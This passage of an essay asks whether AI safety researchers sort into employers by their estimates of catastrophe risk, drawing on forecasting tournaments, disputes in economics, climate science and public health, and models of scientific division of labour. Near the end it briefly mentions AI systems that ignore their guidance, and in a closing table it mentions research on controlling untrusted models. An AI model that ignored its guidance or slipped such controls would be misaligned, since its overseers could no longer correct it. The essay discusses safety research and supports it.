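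People may move less than halfway. The 2022 tournament put experts and superforecasters in teams, gave them background reading and paid them for arguments that persuaded others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of this did not materially change either side's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* adds that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear war. If part of a person's p(doom) comes from a general tendency to see danger, a new employer would have to change that tendency as well as their opinion of AI.

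The tournament did not closely resemble a workplace. Participants commenting on the Institute's announcement said that they communicated through written threads, that replies often took more than a week, and that most teammates used anonymous usernames. One suspected that strong team identities had made people more stubborn. Colleagues see one another daily for years, eat lunch together and sometimes have a stake in the same company. The tournament is good evidence that arguments alone rarely change a p(doom), but it doesn't show whether years in one workplace would.

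### Hiring from outside and leaving the field

The pool also changes when people enter or leave the field, even if nobody changes their mind. Each example in the next table makes one change to the 40/10 case.

| What happens | Field's average | Field's standard deviation | Between share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 20 points | 36% |
| A doubles by hiring outsiders with the same mix of views as its staff | 26% | 19.6 points | 33% |
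| A's ten worried staff move to B | 30% | 20 points | 67% |
| A's ten worried staff leave the field | 27.8% | 19.9 points | 64% |
| The minority in both organizations leaves the field | 30% | 20 points | 100% |

When A doubles, it has 100 people averaging 18% and B still has 50 averaging 42%, so the average across all 150 is 26%. The median changes more. Before A's expansion, half the field said 10% and half said 50%. Afterwards 60% say 10%, so the median is 10%. Real estimates are not bunched at two values, so their median would move more smoothly, but it can still be more sensitive to hiring than it looks.

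The effect depends on where A's recruits come from. If A had hired people away from B, the pool would not have changed. The recruits in the example already held their beliefs before joining A, but they were outside the field then and nobody surveyed them. The field's average changed because joining A added them to the pool.

Averaging the two organizations' averages, instead of everyone's estimates, would still give 30% after the expansion. A journalist who interviews one spokesperson per organization does something similar, as does a conference that invites one speaker from each. Averaging by organization gives small ones such as MIRI as much weight as large employers, while averaging individual estimates favours the large employers. There is also no good forecasting record to weight people by, because in a follow-up to the tournament, experts' accuracy on near-term questions had no meaningful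 relationship with their long-term risk estimates.

The real effect depends on how fast organizations grow and how much their recruits' estimates differ from everyone else's. If 100 of the employees whom Anthropic moved to safety and security work in November 2026 joined a field of 1,100, and their estimates averaged ten points below everyone else's, the field's average would fall by less than one point. The choice between the two counts of company safety staff makes a bigger difference. If company staff averaged 20 points lower than the rest, switching from the 2025 tally (a tenth of the field) to Olson's count (about 27%) would lower the field's average by about 3.5 points with no new hires.

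Exit also sorts people by opinion. If A's ten worried people leave, everyone remaining at A agrees, and the share of disagreement that lies between organizations rises to about two-thirds, whether they move to B or quit the field. The field's average falls by more than two points only if they quit, because their estimates then no longer count. The 2021 survey's organizer partly addressed this problem by inviting people who had recently left OpenAI. A survey of only current staff would miss people like Coxon and Kokotajlo unless they found another job in the field.

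When the minority leaves both organizations at the same rate, the field loses 20 people, but its average stays at 30% and its spread doesn't change. A survey that tracked only the average and spread would not show that both organizations had become unanimous.

Dropping out of a survey can change its overall estimate, just as leaving the field can change the field's overall view. According to a commenter on the Institute's announcement, 51% of the tournament's experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. If the two groups had started at equal size, experts would have made up only 38% of those who remained, and a pooled estimate would have leaned towards the superforecasters' lower figures. The commenter thought that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas and so more likely to take extinction seriously, which would push the estimate back up. This explanation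 is a guess, since nobody measured the participants' personalities.

People who never enter the field probably affect its overall view more than people who leave. The lowest answer to the misalignment question in 2021 was 2%, while the median superforecaster in 2022 gave 0.38% for extinction by 2100. The two questions differed, but few people with estimates below 1% seem to work on preventing an AI catastrophe. The 59 answers from the 2026 summit of safety leaders averaged 34%. Adding 59 people who put the risk at 1% would cut the average to 17.5%. That is a far larger change than moves between employers, influence or departures produce in the examples above.

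## What happened when experts sorted by view in economics, climate science and public health?

Economists at different employers differ in outlook, but the differences are small compared with what economists agree on. In climate science, opinions differed mostly by specialty, and the people who knew most about the question agreed almost unanimously. Sorting was strongest in public health, where nearly every review article by authors with tobacco industry ties concluded that passive smoking was harmless. Outsiders misjudged economists and climate scientists, usually by overestimating disagreement and only occasionally by mistaking one group's view for the whole field's.

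### Freshwater and saltwater economists

Since the 1970s, economists have divided leading American departments into "freshwater" ones near the Great Lakes, such as Chicago, Minnesota and Rochester, and "saltwater" ones on the coasts, such as Harvard, MIT and Berkeley. Freshwater economists have a reputation for trusting markets, and saltwater economists for wanting governments to correct market failures and fight recessions.

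Önder and Terviö, in *Is Economics a House Divided*, tested whether the two groups read each other's work, using citations in 102 journals from 1990 to 2010 and excluding those within a single university. They tried all 92,378 ways of splitting the top 20 universities into two groups of ten, and the split with the fewest citations across it closely matched the reputed one. Because a search through so many splits will always find one that looks strong, they repeated it on randomly shuffled citation patterns. The real division was far stronger than chance would produce. Still, authors cited universities in their own group only about 16% more than those in the other, and people often cite work they disagree with.

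The University of Chicago's business school regularly asks a panel of leading economists from seven top departments whether they agree with statements about policy. In *Views among Economists*, Gordon and Dahl (2013) analysed 41 members' answers to 80 questions. Only 6% of the answers contradicted the consensus, and on 32 questions nobody contradicted it. Gordon and Dahl also compared each pair of members and found that those who shared a department or a PhD school agreed no more than those who didn't. But answers were 8 percentage points less likely to contradict the consensus on questions with a large academic literature than on questions with none.

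Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016), in *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*, reanalysed the same panel using nearly 200 questions and reached a different conclusion. For 47 members, they calculated the scale along which answers varied most, with supporters of the 2009 fiscal stimulus and a higher minimum wage at one end and supporters of school vouchers at the other. Economists in saltwater departments leaned towards intervention, and the gap was still about three times its standard error after they allowed for party ties, age, sex, birthplace, outside work and six research specialisms. The university where someone had trained made no detectable difference.

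The department effect conflicts less with Gordon and Dahl's result than it seems to. The scale captured only 10% to 12% of the variation in the panel's answers. Adding the type of department to a model that already included party ties raised the share of the scale's variation that the model explained from 19% to 43%. By a rough calculation, departments accounted for a quarter of that 10% to 12%, or about 3% of the variation in answers. An effect that small is easily lost in an average over all questions, many of which had textbook answers. Van Gunten and colleagues also found many economists from both kinds of department in the middle of the scale, so they called the profession "aligned" rather than polarized.

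The panel is small and its organizers chose members for variety, so it can't show how large the gap is across the profession. *Mapping economists' belief spaces using survey data* (Van Gunten, 2023) used representative surveys and again found that economists' policy views line up ideologically despite fairly high agreement. It found no separate split over Keynesian policies for managing recessions, although that was the dispute behind the freshwater and saltwater labels.

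### Do economists' views come from their employers?

In *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024) estimated economists' political views without surveying them. They identified 2,471 economists who had donated to political campaigns or signed political petitions, and trained a program to predict their side from the phrases in their academic papers. Given one left-leaning and one right-leaning author who were new to it, the program ranked them correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its predictions also matched the Chicago panel's answers to the questions on which Gordon and Dahl had found no liberal or conservative camps.

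Economists with freshwater ties leaned right and those with saltwater ties leaned left. A tie could be a current job, a first job or a PhD, so this is weaker evidence about employers than it sounds. Economists in finance and macroeconomics also leaned right, while those in labour economics leaned left. Predictions of an author's politics from the first half of their publications agreed closely with predictions from the second half. That fits selection better than influence, since a department that changed its members' politics should have changed their later papers too. But a department could still have influenced people before they published much.

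Economists' political leanings also correlated with their research results. One example is the estimate of how strongly top earners' taxable income responds to tax, which economists use to work out the best top tax rate. If the estimate is *ε*, a standard formula for the rate is 1/(1 + 1.5*ε*), so the average estimate of 0.31 gives 68%. In this literature, the predicted estimate was about 0.24 higher for the most right-leaning authors than for the most left-leaning, which lowers the best rate from 77% to 60%. Jelveh and colleagues did not claim that politics caused the difference, since a result can also change a researcher's politics.

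People may also judge a claim by who makes it. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said*, asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries to rate 15 statements by prominent economists. They randomly attributed each statement to a mainstream author, a less mainstream one, or nobody. Compared with the mainstream name, agreement was 7.3% lower with the less mainstream name and 11.3% lower with no name. Yet 82% of participants said people should judge a statement only by its content.

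Javdani and Chang concluded that economists show both ideological bias and deference to authority. The evidence for deference is clearer, because economists agreed more with statements credited to less mainstream authors than with statements credited to no one. Some of the gap in agreement between mainstream and less mainstream authors could come from fame rather than ideology. The experiment shows how sorting could sustain itself, though it didn't compare employers. If people discount arguments from authors outside their own camp, evidence will pass more easily within camps than between them.

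### How outsiders read economists

Gordon and Dahl found no group on the panel whose members agreed with one another against the rest. They thought economists look more divided than they are partly because media debates pair economists with opposite views. Politicians' economic advisers add to this impression because they defend their employer's position in public, whatever they advise in private.

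The blog post *An Amazing Consensus among Economists* objected to treating 41 people from seven departments as the voice of economists in general. It cited a broader survey in which professors who voted Democratic often answered quite differently from those who voted Republican, and in which only 49.3% opposed raising the minimum wage. The objection is fair, but it concerns letting a small elite stand in for the profession, and nobody in this exchange had mistaken one university's view for the field's.

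### Climate scientists, geologists and weather forecasters

In a short survey published in 2009, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman of the University of Illinois at Chicago asked 10,257 Earth scientists, among other things, whether human activity was a significant contributing factor in changing global temperatures. About 31% replied.

| Group | People | Answered yes |
|---|---|---|
| Economic geologists | 103 | 47% |
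| Meteorologists | 36 | 64% |
| Everyone who replied | 3,146 | 82% |
| Climate scientists who published mostly on climate change | 77 | 97% |

The gap is mainly evidence about specialism rather than employers. Economic geologists study deposits of oil, coal and metals, and news coverage called them petroleum geologists. But the mailing list came from a directory of universities, state geological surveys and federal research centres, and did not set out to include oil company staff. Some of the 103 may have worked in the industry earlier or advised it.

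The economic geologists also had little effect on the overall result. They were 3% of the sample, and the gap between them and everyone else accounts for only about 3% of the disagreement, by the variance calculation used for the 2021 AI survey. A clear majority of the field shared a view despite the economic geologists' doubts.

The survey drew published criticism, which Doran and Zimmerman (2009) answered the same year in *Reply to Comments on "Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change"*. An obvious weakness is that the 97% figure rests on 77 people. Myers, Doran and colleagues (2021) repeated the survey ten years later in *Consensus revisited* and found 91% to 100% agreement, generally rising with expertise. Of 153 people whose climate expertise they had independently confirmed, 98.7% said the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity, a stronger claim than the one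 in the 2009 question. Agreement among meteorologists rose from 64% to 91%. This suggests that specialists outside climate science moved towards the climate scientists' view as evidence built up, although the two surveys did not follow the same individuals.

*Science or Science Fiction?* (Lefsrud and Meyer, 2012) came closer to testing the effect of employers. It sorted 1,077 engineers and geoscientists in Alberta, where oil dominates the economy, by how they explained climate change in written answers. The largest group, 36%, thought humans were the main cause and supported the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty then in force. Another 24% thought natural forces were overwhelming, 17% were fatalists, 10% put economic costs first, and 5% wanted better regulation but were less sure about the cause. Lefsrud and Meyer described much of the scepticism as professionals defending their industry.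 Because they were studying how people argue, their results can't show how much an oil job adds to the effect of an oil geologist's training.

In 2013, a Forbes columnist reported the Alberta study as proof that most scientists were sceptical of a global warming crisis. Lefsrud and Meyer replied that their survey was not representative and could not show what scientists in general believe. Of the cases in these fields, this is the clearest example of an outsider mistaking the opinions of one industry's professionals for those of the whole field.

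The same columnist used a survey of the American Meteorological Society, whose members include many weather forecasters, in much the same way later that year. The survey, published by Stenhouse, Maibach and colleagues in 2014 as *Meteorologists' Views about Global Warming*, received answers from about 1,850 members, a 26% response rate. Only 52% said that warming was happening and was mostly caused by humans. Among those who published mainly on climate, the figure was 78%, and 93% thought that humans had at least contributed. The strongest predictor of accepting human-caused warming was the belief that other scientists agreed about it, ahead of political ideology and expertise. In a 2016 survey of the society by Maibach and colleagues, 67% of members attributed climate change over the previous 50 years mostly or entirely to human activity.

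The public underestimated how much climate scientists agreed. *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* cites a 2013 survey in which only 22% of American adults thought that more than 80% of climate scientists agreed that human-caused warming was happening. In a 2016 Pew poll cited by Lynas (2021), 27% thought that almost all scientists agreed. Organized campaigns contributed to the confusion. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* describes the 1995 Leipzig Declaration, which disputed the consensus and carried 105 signatures. Many signatories worked in unrelated fields, and 12 listed people denied signing it.

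### Passive smoking

Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 review articles and checked whether their authors had ties to the tobacco industry, such as research funding. Of the 31 reviews by authors with such ties, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%).

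They then allowed for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, and only industry affiliation still predicted the conclusion. The odds that an affiliated author would find passive smoking harmless were 88 times those for other authors. The true ratio is very uncertain because only two affiliated reviews reached the opposite conclusion, but it is large even at the bottom of the 95% confidence interval, which ran from about 16 to 477.

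By the same variance calculation, industry affiliation accounts for 57% of the disagreement among the reviews, which happens to be the same share that the gap between MIRI and everyone else accounted for in the 2021 AI survey. This measures how strong the sorting is but doesn't explain its cause. Tobacco companies could have paid researchers who already doubted the danger, or their money could have changed what researchers wrote. Barnes and Bero couldn't separate the two because they had no record of researchers' opinions before they were funded.

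A clear majority of reviewers without industry ties concluded that passive smoking was harmful, and later evidence confirmed that it causes lung cancer and heart disease. But 37% of all 106 reviews disagreed, so readers who didn't check affiliations might have thought the question was open. Sorting by sponsor misled readers here because the reviews looked like independent contributions to one scientific debate.

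### Two camps on salt

Researchers have argued for decades over whether whole populations should eat less salt. Trinquart, Johns and Galea (2016), in *Why do we think we know what we know?*, found 269 reports on the question from 1978 to 2014. Of these, 54% supported the idea that eating less salt improves health, 33% contradicted it and 13% were inconclusive. Reports were about 1.5 times as likely to cite a report that shared their conclusion as one that didn't.

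The two sides of the salt dispute didn't agree on which studies counted. Ten systematic reviews, which are meant to gather all the relevant evidence, included 48 original studies between them. If one review included a study, the chance that another also included it was only 27%. Some models of science treat a lasting split like this as useful, but it made the overall state of the evidence hard for outsiders to judge. Trinquart and colleagues sorted reports by conclusion, not by the author's employer, so the salt dispute shows that a field can form camps but not whether employers played a part.

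Later work strengthened the case for cutting salt. Neal and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Salt Substitution on Cardiovascular Events and Death*, followed about 21,000 people in rural China who had had a stroke or were at high risk of one. Those who used a salt substitute had 14% fewer strokes than those who used ordinary salt. The substitute replaced some of the sodium with potassium, which also lowers blood pressure, so the trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from eating less sodium.

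### Rival statements on Covid-19

In October 2020, two groups of scientists published opposite advice on the pandemic. The Great Barrington Declaration, by Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard, proposed that people at low risk return to normal life and build up immunity while society protected the vulnerable. The John Snow Memorandum, which 31 researchers published in *The Lancet*, called this approach "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence" and urged governments to suppress the virus.

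The most prominent signatories' universities did not predict which side they took. Marc Lipsitch and William Hanage, who signed the memorandum, worked at Harvard, as did Kulldorff. Trisha Greenhalgh, who also signed it, worked at Oxford, as did Gupta. This is the clearest case in these fields of bitter disagreement within institutions rather than between them.

Neither statement was a survey, so the number of signatures couldn't show how many experts were on each side. The declaration's online form also accepted invented names, including "Dr. Johnny Bananas". *Citation impact and social media visibility of Great Barrington and John Snow signatories* (Ioannidis, 2022) compared the original signatories' research records. It found that 21 of the declaration's 47 key signatories and 15 of the 34 it counted for the memorandum were among the world's most-cited scientists, about 45% of each group.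 Ioannidis was a prominent critic of lockdowns, and citations in other fields are a poor guide to expertise in epidemics.

The US health secretary met the three scientists who wrote the declaration the day after they signed it, while Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, dismissed them in an email as "fringe" epidemiologists. Vaccination began two months later, which left little chance to see how their plan would have worked.

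### How far the comparison with AI safety goes

Economics offers the most useful parallel. Gordon and Dahl found that economists disagreed most on questions with little research behind them, and there is little research on the chance of an AI catastrophe. AI researchers have to rely more on their prior beliefs, which may have led them to their employers. Differences in p(doom) between employers could therefore be much larger than the differences between economics departments, even if researchers agreed about most technical findings.

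The passive smoking case is a poor model for p(doom) at AI companies, even though they also profit if people think their product is safe. Almost all the tobacco-affiliated authors reached the conclusion that suited the industry, whereas Anthropic's Hubinger and Marks have publicly warned of extinction. The comparison more closely fits a narrower belief that suits AI companies, that it is better for a careful company to build frontier AI than to leave it to others. Zarkesh thought his own judgement had been biased on much the same question.

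For passive smoking and climate change, later evidence showed which group was right, so observers can look back and call one side biased. AI safety has no settled outcome to check views against. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5% and another at 40%. Ten safe years would barely help show whose estimate was better, because both researchers thought those years would probably be safe. If a catastrophe happened, the answer would come too late to be useful.

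Expertise is also a weaker guide to AI risk than to climate science, where agreement rose with specialization, which is a good reason to trust the specialists. Safety researchers are more worried about AI than other AI researchers are, but many chose the field because they were already worried. It is also unclear who counts as a specialist. A researcher who tests unreleased models and one who studies the theory of goal-directed systems each have relevant knowledge that the other lacks.

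AI safety also has far fewer employers. Önder and Terviö could compare ten universities with ten others, so one unusual department could not produce the whole result. Only about five frontier companies exist, and most of the public warnings from their safety staff have come from Anthropic. Among nonprofits, MIRI alone produced most of the gap in the 2021 survey. An apparent difference between companies and nonprofits could therefore be a difference between Anthropic and MIRI, and surveying more people at each would not solve that problem.

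The Chicago panel suggests a way to learn more from a small group. Its members each answered dozens of questions, which let Van Gunten and colleagues place them fairly reliably on one scale. For the 31 members who appear in both halves of the data, the two placements had a correlation of 0.85. The single estimates in the 2021 AI survey were much less stable, by several respondents' own account. Safety researchers' answers to 50 narrower questions, about which methods work, how models will behave as they improve and what rival companies would do, should place them more reliably than a single p(doom) estimate.

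## Is it useful for a field to stay divided between organizations?

Research often goes better when scientists try several approaches at once, and disagreement about which one is best can produce that variety. But people can also spread their effort without disagreeing, and they can do either within one organization. In computer models of science, a split can become permanent when people discount evidence from those who disagree with them. In AI safety, sorting probably helps a few unpopular approaches survive, but it may also make each side slower to learn from the other.

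### Ten researchers and two approaches

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked whether scientists who each reason well could still do badly as a group. He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule, either by studying X-ray photographs or by guessing and building models. They all agreed that X-rays were more likely to work, so they all used X-rays and never found the structure, because only model-building could have revealed it.

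In a hypothetical example, ten researchers can each work on one of two approaches to a problem, and exactly one approach is right. The favourite has a 70% chance of being right and the long shot has 30%. Nobody on the wrong approach can solve the problem. Each person on the right approach has a 20% chance of solving it, independently of the others, so the chance that at least one of *n* people on that approach succeeds is 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

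| People on the favourite | People on the long shot | Chance that someone solves the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 62% |
| 9 | 1 | 67% |
| 8 | 2 | 69% |
| 7 | 3 | 70% |
| 6 | 4 | 69% |
| 5 | 5 | 67% |
| 4 | 6 | 63% |
| 3 | 7 | 58% |

Each extra person on the same approach adds less than the one before. The tenth person on the favourite raises the chance of success by only 1.9 points, because if the favourite is right, the other nine will probably solve the problem anyway. The same researcher would add 6 points (0.3 × 0.2) as the only person on the long shot.

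If all ten know the odds and each backs the likelier approach, they all choose the favourite and the group gives up more than seven points. If seven think the favourite is likelier and three think the long shot is, the group reaches the best split when each follows their own judgement. But disagreement can also leave the group worse off than if everyone had agreed on the favourite, as it would if seven of the ten wrongly preferred the long shot.

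Kitcher's historical examples include Joseph Priestley, who wrongly defended phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning objects released, after nearly everyone else had given it up. Another is Alexander du Toit, who kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physics seemed to rule it out, and turned out to be right. Kitcher thought both fields were better off for having someone give the unpopular theory every chance.

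### Larger fields and shorter deadlines

For cases like this one, Kitcher's formula puts the best number of people on the favourite at

*N*/2 + ln(*p*₁/*p*₂) / 2*k*

where *N* is the number of researchers, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances that the favourite and the long shot are right, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. Here *k* is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22, and the formula gives 6.9 people out of ten.

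With 100 researchers and the same odds, the best split puts 52 on the favourite. But putting 90 on the favourite and 10 on the long shot already gives a 97% chance of success, compared with 70% if all 100 choose the favourite. An unpopular approach needs enough people for a fair try, which can be a small share of a large field.

A shorter deadline weakens the case for dividing. If the ten researchers had half as much time, and their chances of success built up steadily, the best split would be nine and one, which would succeed 47.5% of the time, compared with 47.1% if all ten worked on the favourite. AI safety researchers who expect superintelligence within two or three years therefore have less reason to want a varied field than those who expect it in twenty, even if they agree about which methods are promising.

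### Rewards that divide people who agree

Kitcher also asked whether selfish motives could spread researchers across approaches. Suppose whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and everyone on the successful approach is equally likely to be the winner. If all ten researchers work on the favourite, each has a 6.2% chance of the prize. Someone who switched alone to the long shot would have a 6.0% chance, so nobody switches.

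Crowding makes the long shot more attractive. If all twenty researchers work on the favourite, each has only a 3.5% chance of being the one who succeeds. Researchers switch until four are working on the long shot, which raises the group's chance of success from 69% to 86%. The best possible split, twelve and eight, would give 90%.

A prize works less well when an approach needs a critical mass before it produces anything, because a researcher who switches alone achieves little. Kitcher's remedy was for whole laboratories to switch when their directors did. A nonprofit that hires a dozen people for one neglected line of research does much the same. This is a good argument for having several organizations, but it would hold even if their staff all had the same p(doom).

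Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defended an existing reward of this kind, the custom of giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He saw it as a way of allocating researchers among programmes to society's benefit. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, objected that this defence assumes findings will hold up when others repeat the work, even though the custom discourages repeating it. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, questioned the defence because of how news of discoveries spreads.

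Kitcher also assumed that everyone could recognize a correct answer, which may not hold in AI safety. If MIRI is right, nobody can test a method for aligning superintelligence before using it on a real one, so a prize for the first solution would go to the most convincing proposal. Splitting the field would also help less than in the ten-researcher case, because the group might adopt a wrong approach that appeared to succeed.

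### Spreading effort without spreading belief

A researcher can work on an approach they consider less likely to succeed. If someone accepts the 70% and 30% odds and sees nine colleagues working on the likelier approach, they add three times as much, by their own estimate, by working on the other one. If everyone reasoned this way, the group would reach the seven-three split without any disagreement.

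Kitcher saw a problem with this solution. People who want only to reach the truth themselves should pursue the theory they think is true, so the choice to work on a less likely one makes sense for people who care about what the whole community finds out. That may require unusual altruism in chemistry, but many AI safety researchers chose the field to prevent a catastrophe, and any successful method would serve that aim, whoever developed it.

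Some people already work on approaches they have doubts about. Carlsmith took a job writing guidance for Claude, although he took seriously the objection that the main danger comes from systems that ignore such guidance. Funders can also pay for research that they think is unlikely to succeed but would matter a great deal if it did.

Belief is useful motivation, because it's hard to spend ten years on something you expect to fail, especially when friends in the field think it's a waste of time. Kitcher listed perseverance and personal loyalties among the traits that could bring a community closer to the best division of effort between approaches. An organization whose staff all believe in an unpopular approach gives them motivation, company and a salary, which is probably the best argument for sorting by belief.

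### Does hearing less help a community learn?

Sorting might also help by limiting what researchers hear from one another. Zollman (2007) studied this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Doctors choose between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each uses the treatment they think is better and updates their belief based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. Only trials of the new treatment produce evidence about which is better, so learning stops if everyone goes back to the old one.

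In Zollman's example, four researchers put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The new treatment is better, and the two more hopeful researchers try it, but by chance both get mildly discouraging results. If all four see both results, even the most hopeful drops to 46%, so they all use the old treatment and never learn that the new one is better. The chance of such bad luck is 16%. If the most hopeful researcher had seen only her own result, she would have dropped only to about 56% and kept testing.

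Something similar seems to have happened in research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist examined samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but he used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Most researchers then dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it around 1980 and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

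Zollman then simulated groups of different sizes, 10,000 times each. Groups in which each person heard from only two neighbours settled on the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone heard from everyone, but they took much longer.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings and found that the benefit appears only when learning is hard. Zollman had assumed success rates of 50% for the old treatment and 50.1% for the new one. In groups of ten, with 1,000 trials per person in each round, the advantage of hearing less fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%. It also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's success rates, the sparse network always found the truth and the fully connected one did so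 99.1% of the time, but the sparse network took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected one.

AI safety may be hard enough for the effect to appear, because the field is small and researchers agree on little about what experiments on today's models show about superintelligence. But Rosenstock and colleagues pointed out that it would be odd to restrict information exactly where good data are scarce. They preferred to let everyone see all the data, while having some people keep testing an approach after it begins to look unpromising and requiring more evidence before anyone gives up on a theory.

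Zollman's results also fit organizations less well than they first seem to. Among all possible networks of six people, the reliable ones had few links and little clustering, meaning that a person's contacts were seldom in contact with one another. An organization is a cluster, since colleagues all talk to each other. A field of close-knit organizations with few links between them has the sparseness that helped in the simulations, but also the clustering that went with worse results. Zollman (2025) described the relationship between the shape of a network and its members' beliefs as "quite complex".

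Rosenstock and colleagues found one of Zollman's conclusions much more robust, as it held in every version of the model they examined. In a 2010 paper, he had argued that a community needs a temporary variety of opinions, which can come from stubborn members as well as from poor communication. The variety should last long enough to test each option fairly and then end. The title of a later paper, *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, sums up the idea.

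### Explorers and followers

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, modelled research on a topic as the exploration of a landscape. Each location represents one combination of questions, instruments, methods and background theories, and its height the importance of what that combination would reveal. The simulated scientists could see only nearby locations. Some ignored one another, "followers" favoured approaches that others had tried, and "mavericks" avoided those approaches.

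Followers did worse than scientists who ignored one another, and mavericks did far better than either. Adding mavericks to a group of followers also made the followers more productive. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that a mixture of cautious and adventurous researchers would be ideal in many fields.

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, 2015) checked the computer code and traced much of the apparent benefit of variety to programming errors in two of the three strategies. Simulated scientists who worked alone, for instance, stood still 98% of the time on flat ground, although the published rule suggested they should keep moving. They then tested groups of ten in which everyone used the same simple strategy.

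| Strategy shared by all ten scientists | Groups that found both peaks | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone, as Weisberg and Muldoon programmed it | 95% | 6,075 |
| Walking in a straight line | 99.8% | 1,855 |
| Wandering at random, then climbing | 98.9% | 249 |

The random wanderers had an unfair advantage, because once they reached a hill they could tell which way was up. Even so, a uniform group that moved around was easily able to beat the original loners. On more rugged landscapes, learning from others helped only in particular circumstances, which researchers may be unable to recognize in advance.

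The criticism weakened the original model more than the general idea. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributed some of Weisberg and Muldoon's results to implausible assumptions and built a different landscape model in which explorers and followers benefit from dividing the work, with one restriction. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, found that variety helped only when the problem was difficult enough. This agrees with Rosenstock and colleagues' results from a different kind of model, so the claim that variety matters most for hard problems doesn't depend on one way of simulating science.

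Followers benefit from mavericks only if they can see what the mavericks have tried. A nonprofit that spends years on an unusual idea helps the rest of the field by publishing its results, including the failures.

### When a split becomes permanent

O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, changed one assumption in the Bala and Goyal model. In their version, everyone sees everyone's results, but researchers trust a colleague's evidence less the further that colleague's belief is from their own. A multiplier *m* sets how fast trust falls. When *m* is 2, researchers ignore evidence from anyone whose estimate differs from theirs by 50 percentage points or more.

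A small disagreement can then reinforce itself. In one of their examples, two researchers put the chance that the new treatment is better at 60% and 30%. The hopeful one tests it and gets good results. Her estimate rises to 88%, but the doubter, who only half trusts her, moves to just 45%. The gap has grown from 30 points to 43, so the doubter will trust her next result even less.

Across all the settings tested, 40% of the simulated communities agreed on the truth, 10% agreed on the wrong answer, and 50% split permanently. Without the mistrust, every community reached agreement, usually on the truth. The 50% figure depends on the choice of settings, and it counts communities with a single holdout as split. Mistrust too weak to cause a permanent split still made agreement take two or three times as long.

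Their real example is a medical dispute over whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Doctors on both sides want to help the same patients and can read the same studies, but one side regards the other as quacks, and the other suspects its opponents of serving industry interests. The two sides in the salt dispute, who tended to cite papers from their own side, may have been in a similar position.

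The 2021 survey offers a rough illustration for AI safety. MIRI's respondents averaged 80% and OpenAI's 21%, a gap of 59 points. If they treated one another's evidence the way researchers in the model do when *m* is 2, the average respondents at the two organizations would learn nothing from each other. But the model is about which of two treatments works better, not p(doom), and nobody has measured how much safety researchers discount one another's results.

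Mistrust may also link people's opinions on unrelated questions. According to *Comment on “Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization”*, a follow-up model by Weatherall and O'Connor produces factions that disagree on several questions at once, even though everyone reports honestly. AI safety doesn't show this pattern strongly. At the 2026 summit, people who expected advanced AI sooner gave only slightly higher risk estimates. Some prominent researchers have also changed their minds as evidence came in. Leike became more hopeful after a year of audits, while Christiano and Pachocki became more worried.

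All the researchers in O'Connor and Weatherall's model are honest and competent, so discounting their evidence is always a mistake. Discounting evidence can be sensible in AI safety, where company staff hold valuable shares and some nonprofits campaign for a ban. But it is a mistake to treat disagreement itself as proof of unreliability. Whether an Anthropic experiment deserves trust depends on its method, on whether outsiders can repeat it, and on Anthropic's record, not on whether the result is reassuring.

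Even if organizations trusted each other's results, they could disagree about what those results prove. MIRI could accept every finding in a company's audit and still think that the behaviour of a weak model reveals little about superintelligence. More communication would not end that disagreement unless the two sides first agreed on which observations would count against each view, such as dangerous behaviour that appears only above a certain level of ability.

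### What AI safety organizations really divide

The case for sorting assumes that organizations with different beliefs do different work. Much of the technical work goes on at both kinds.

| Approach | At frontier companies | Outside them |
|---|---|---|
| Training models to behave well | Yes, at all the leading safety teams | Limited by access to models |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | Yes | METR, Apollo Research |
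| Using models safely without trusting them | Yes, as Google DeepMind's second line of defence | Redwood Research |
| Formal proofs and the theory of goal-directed systems | Little or none in papers from 2022 to mid-2024 | A few small groups |
| Stopping or slowing development | Petitions and some public advocacy by staff | MIRI, Pause AI |

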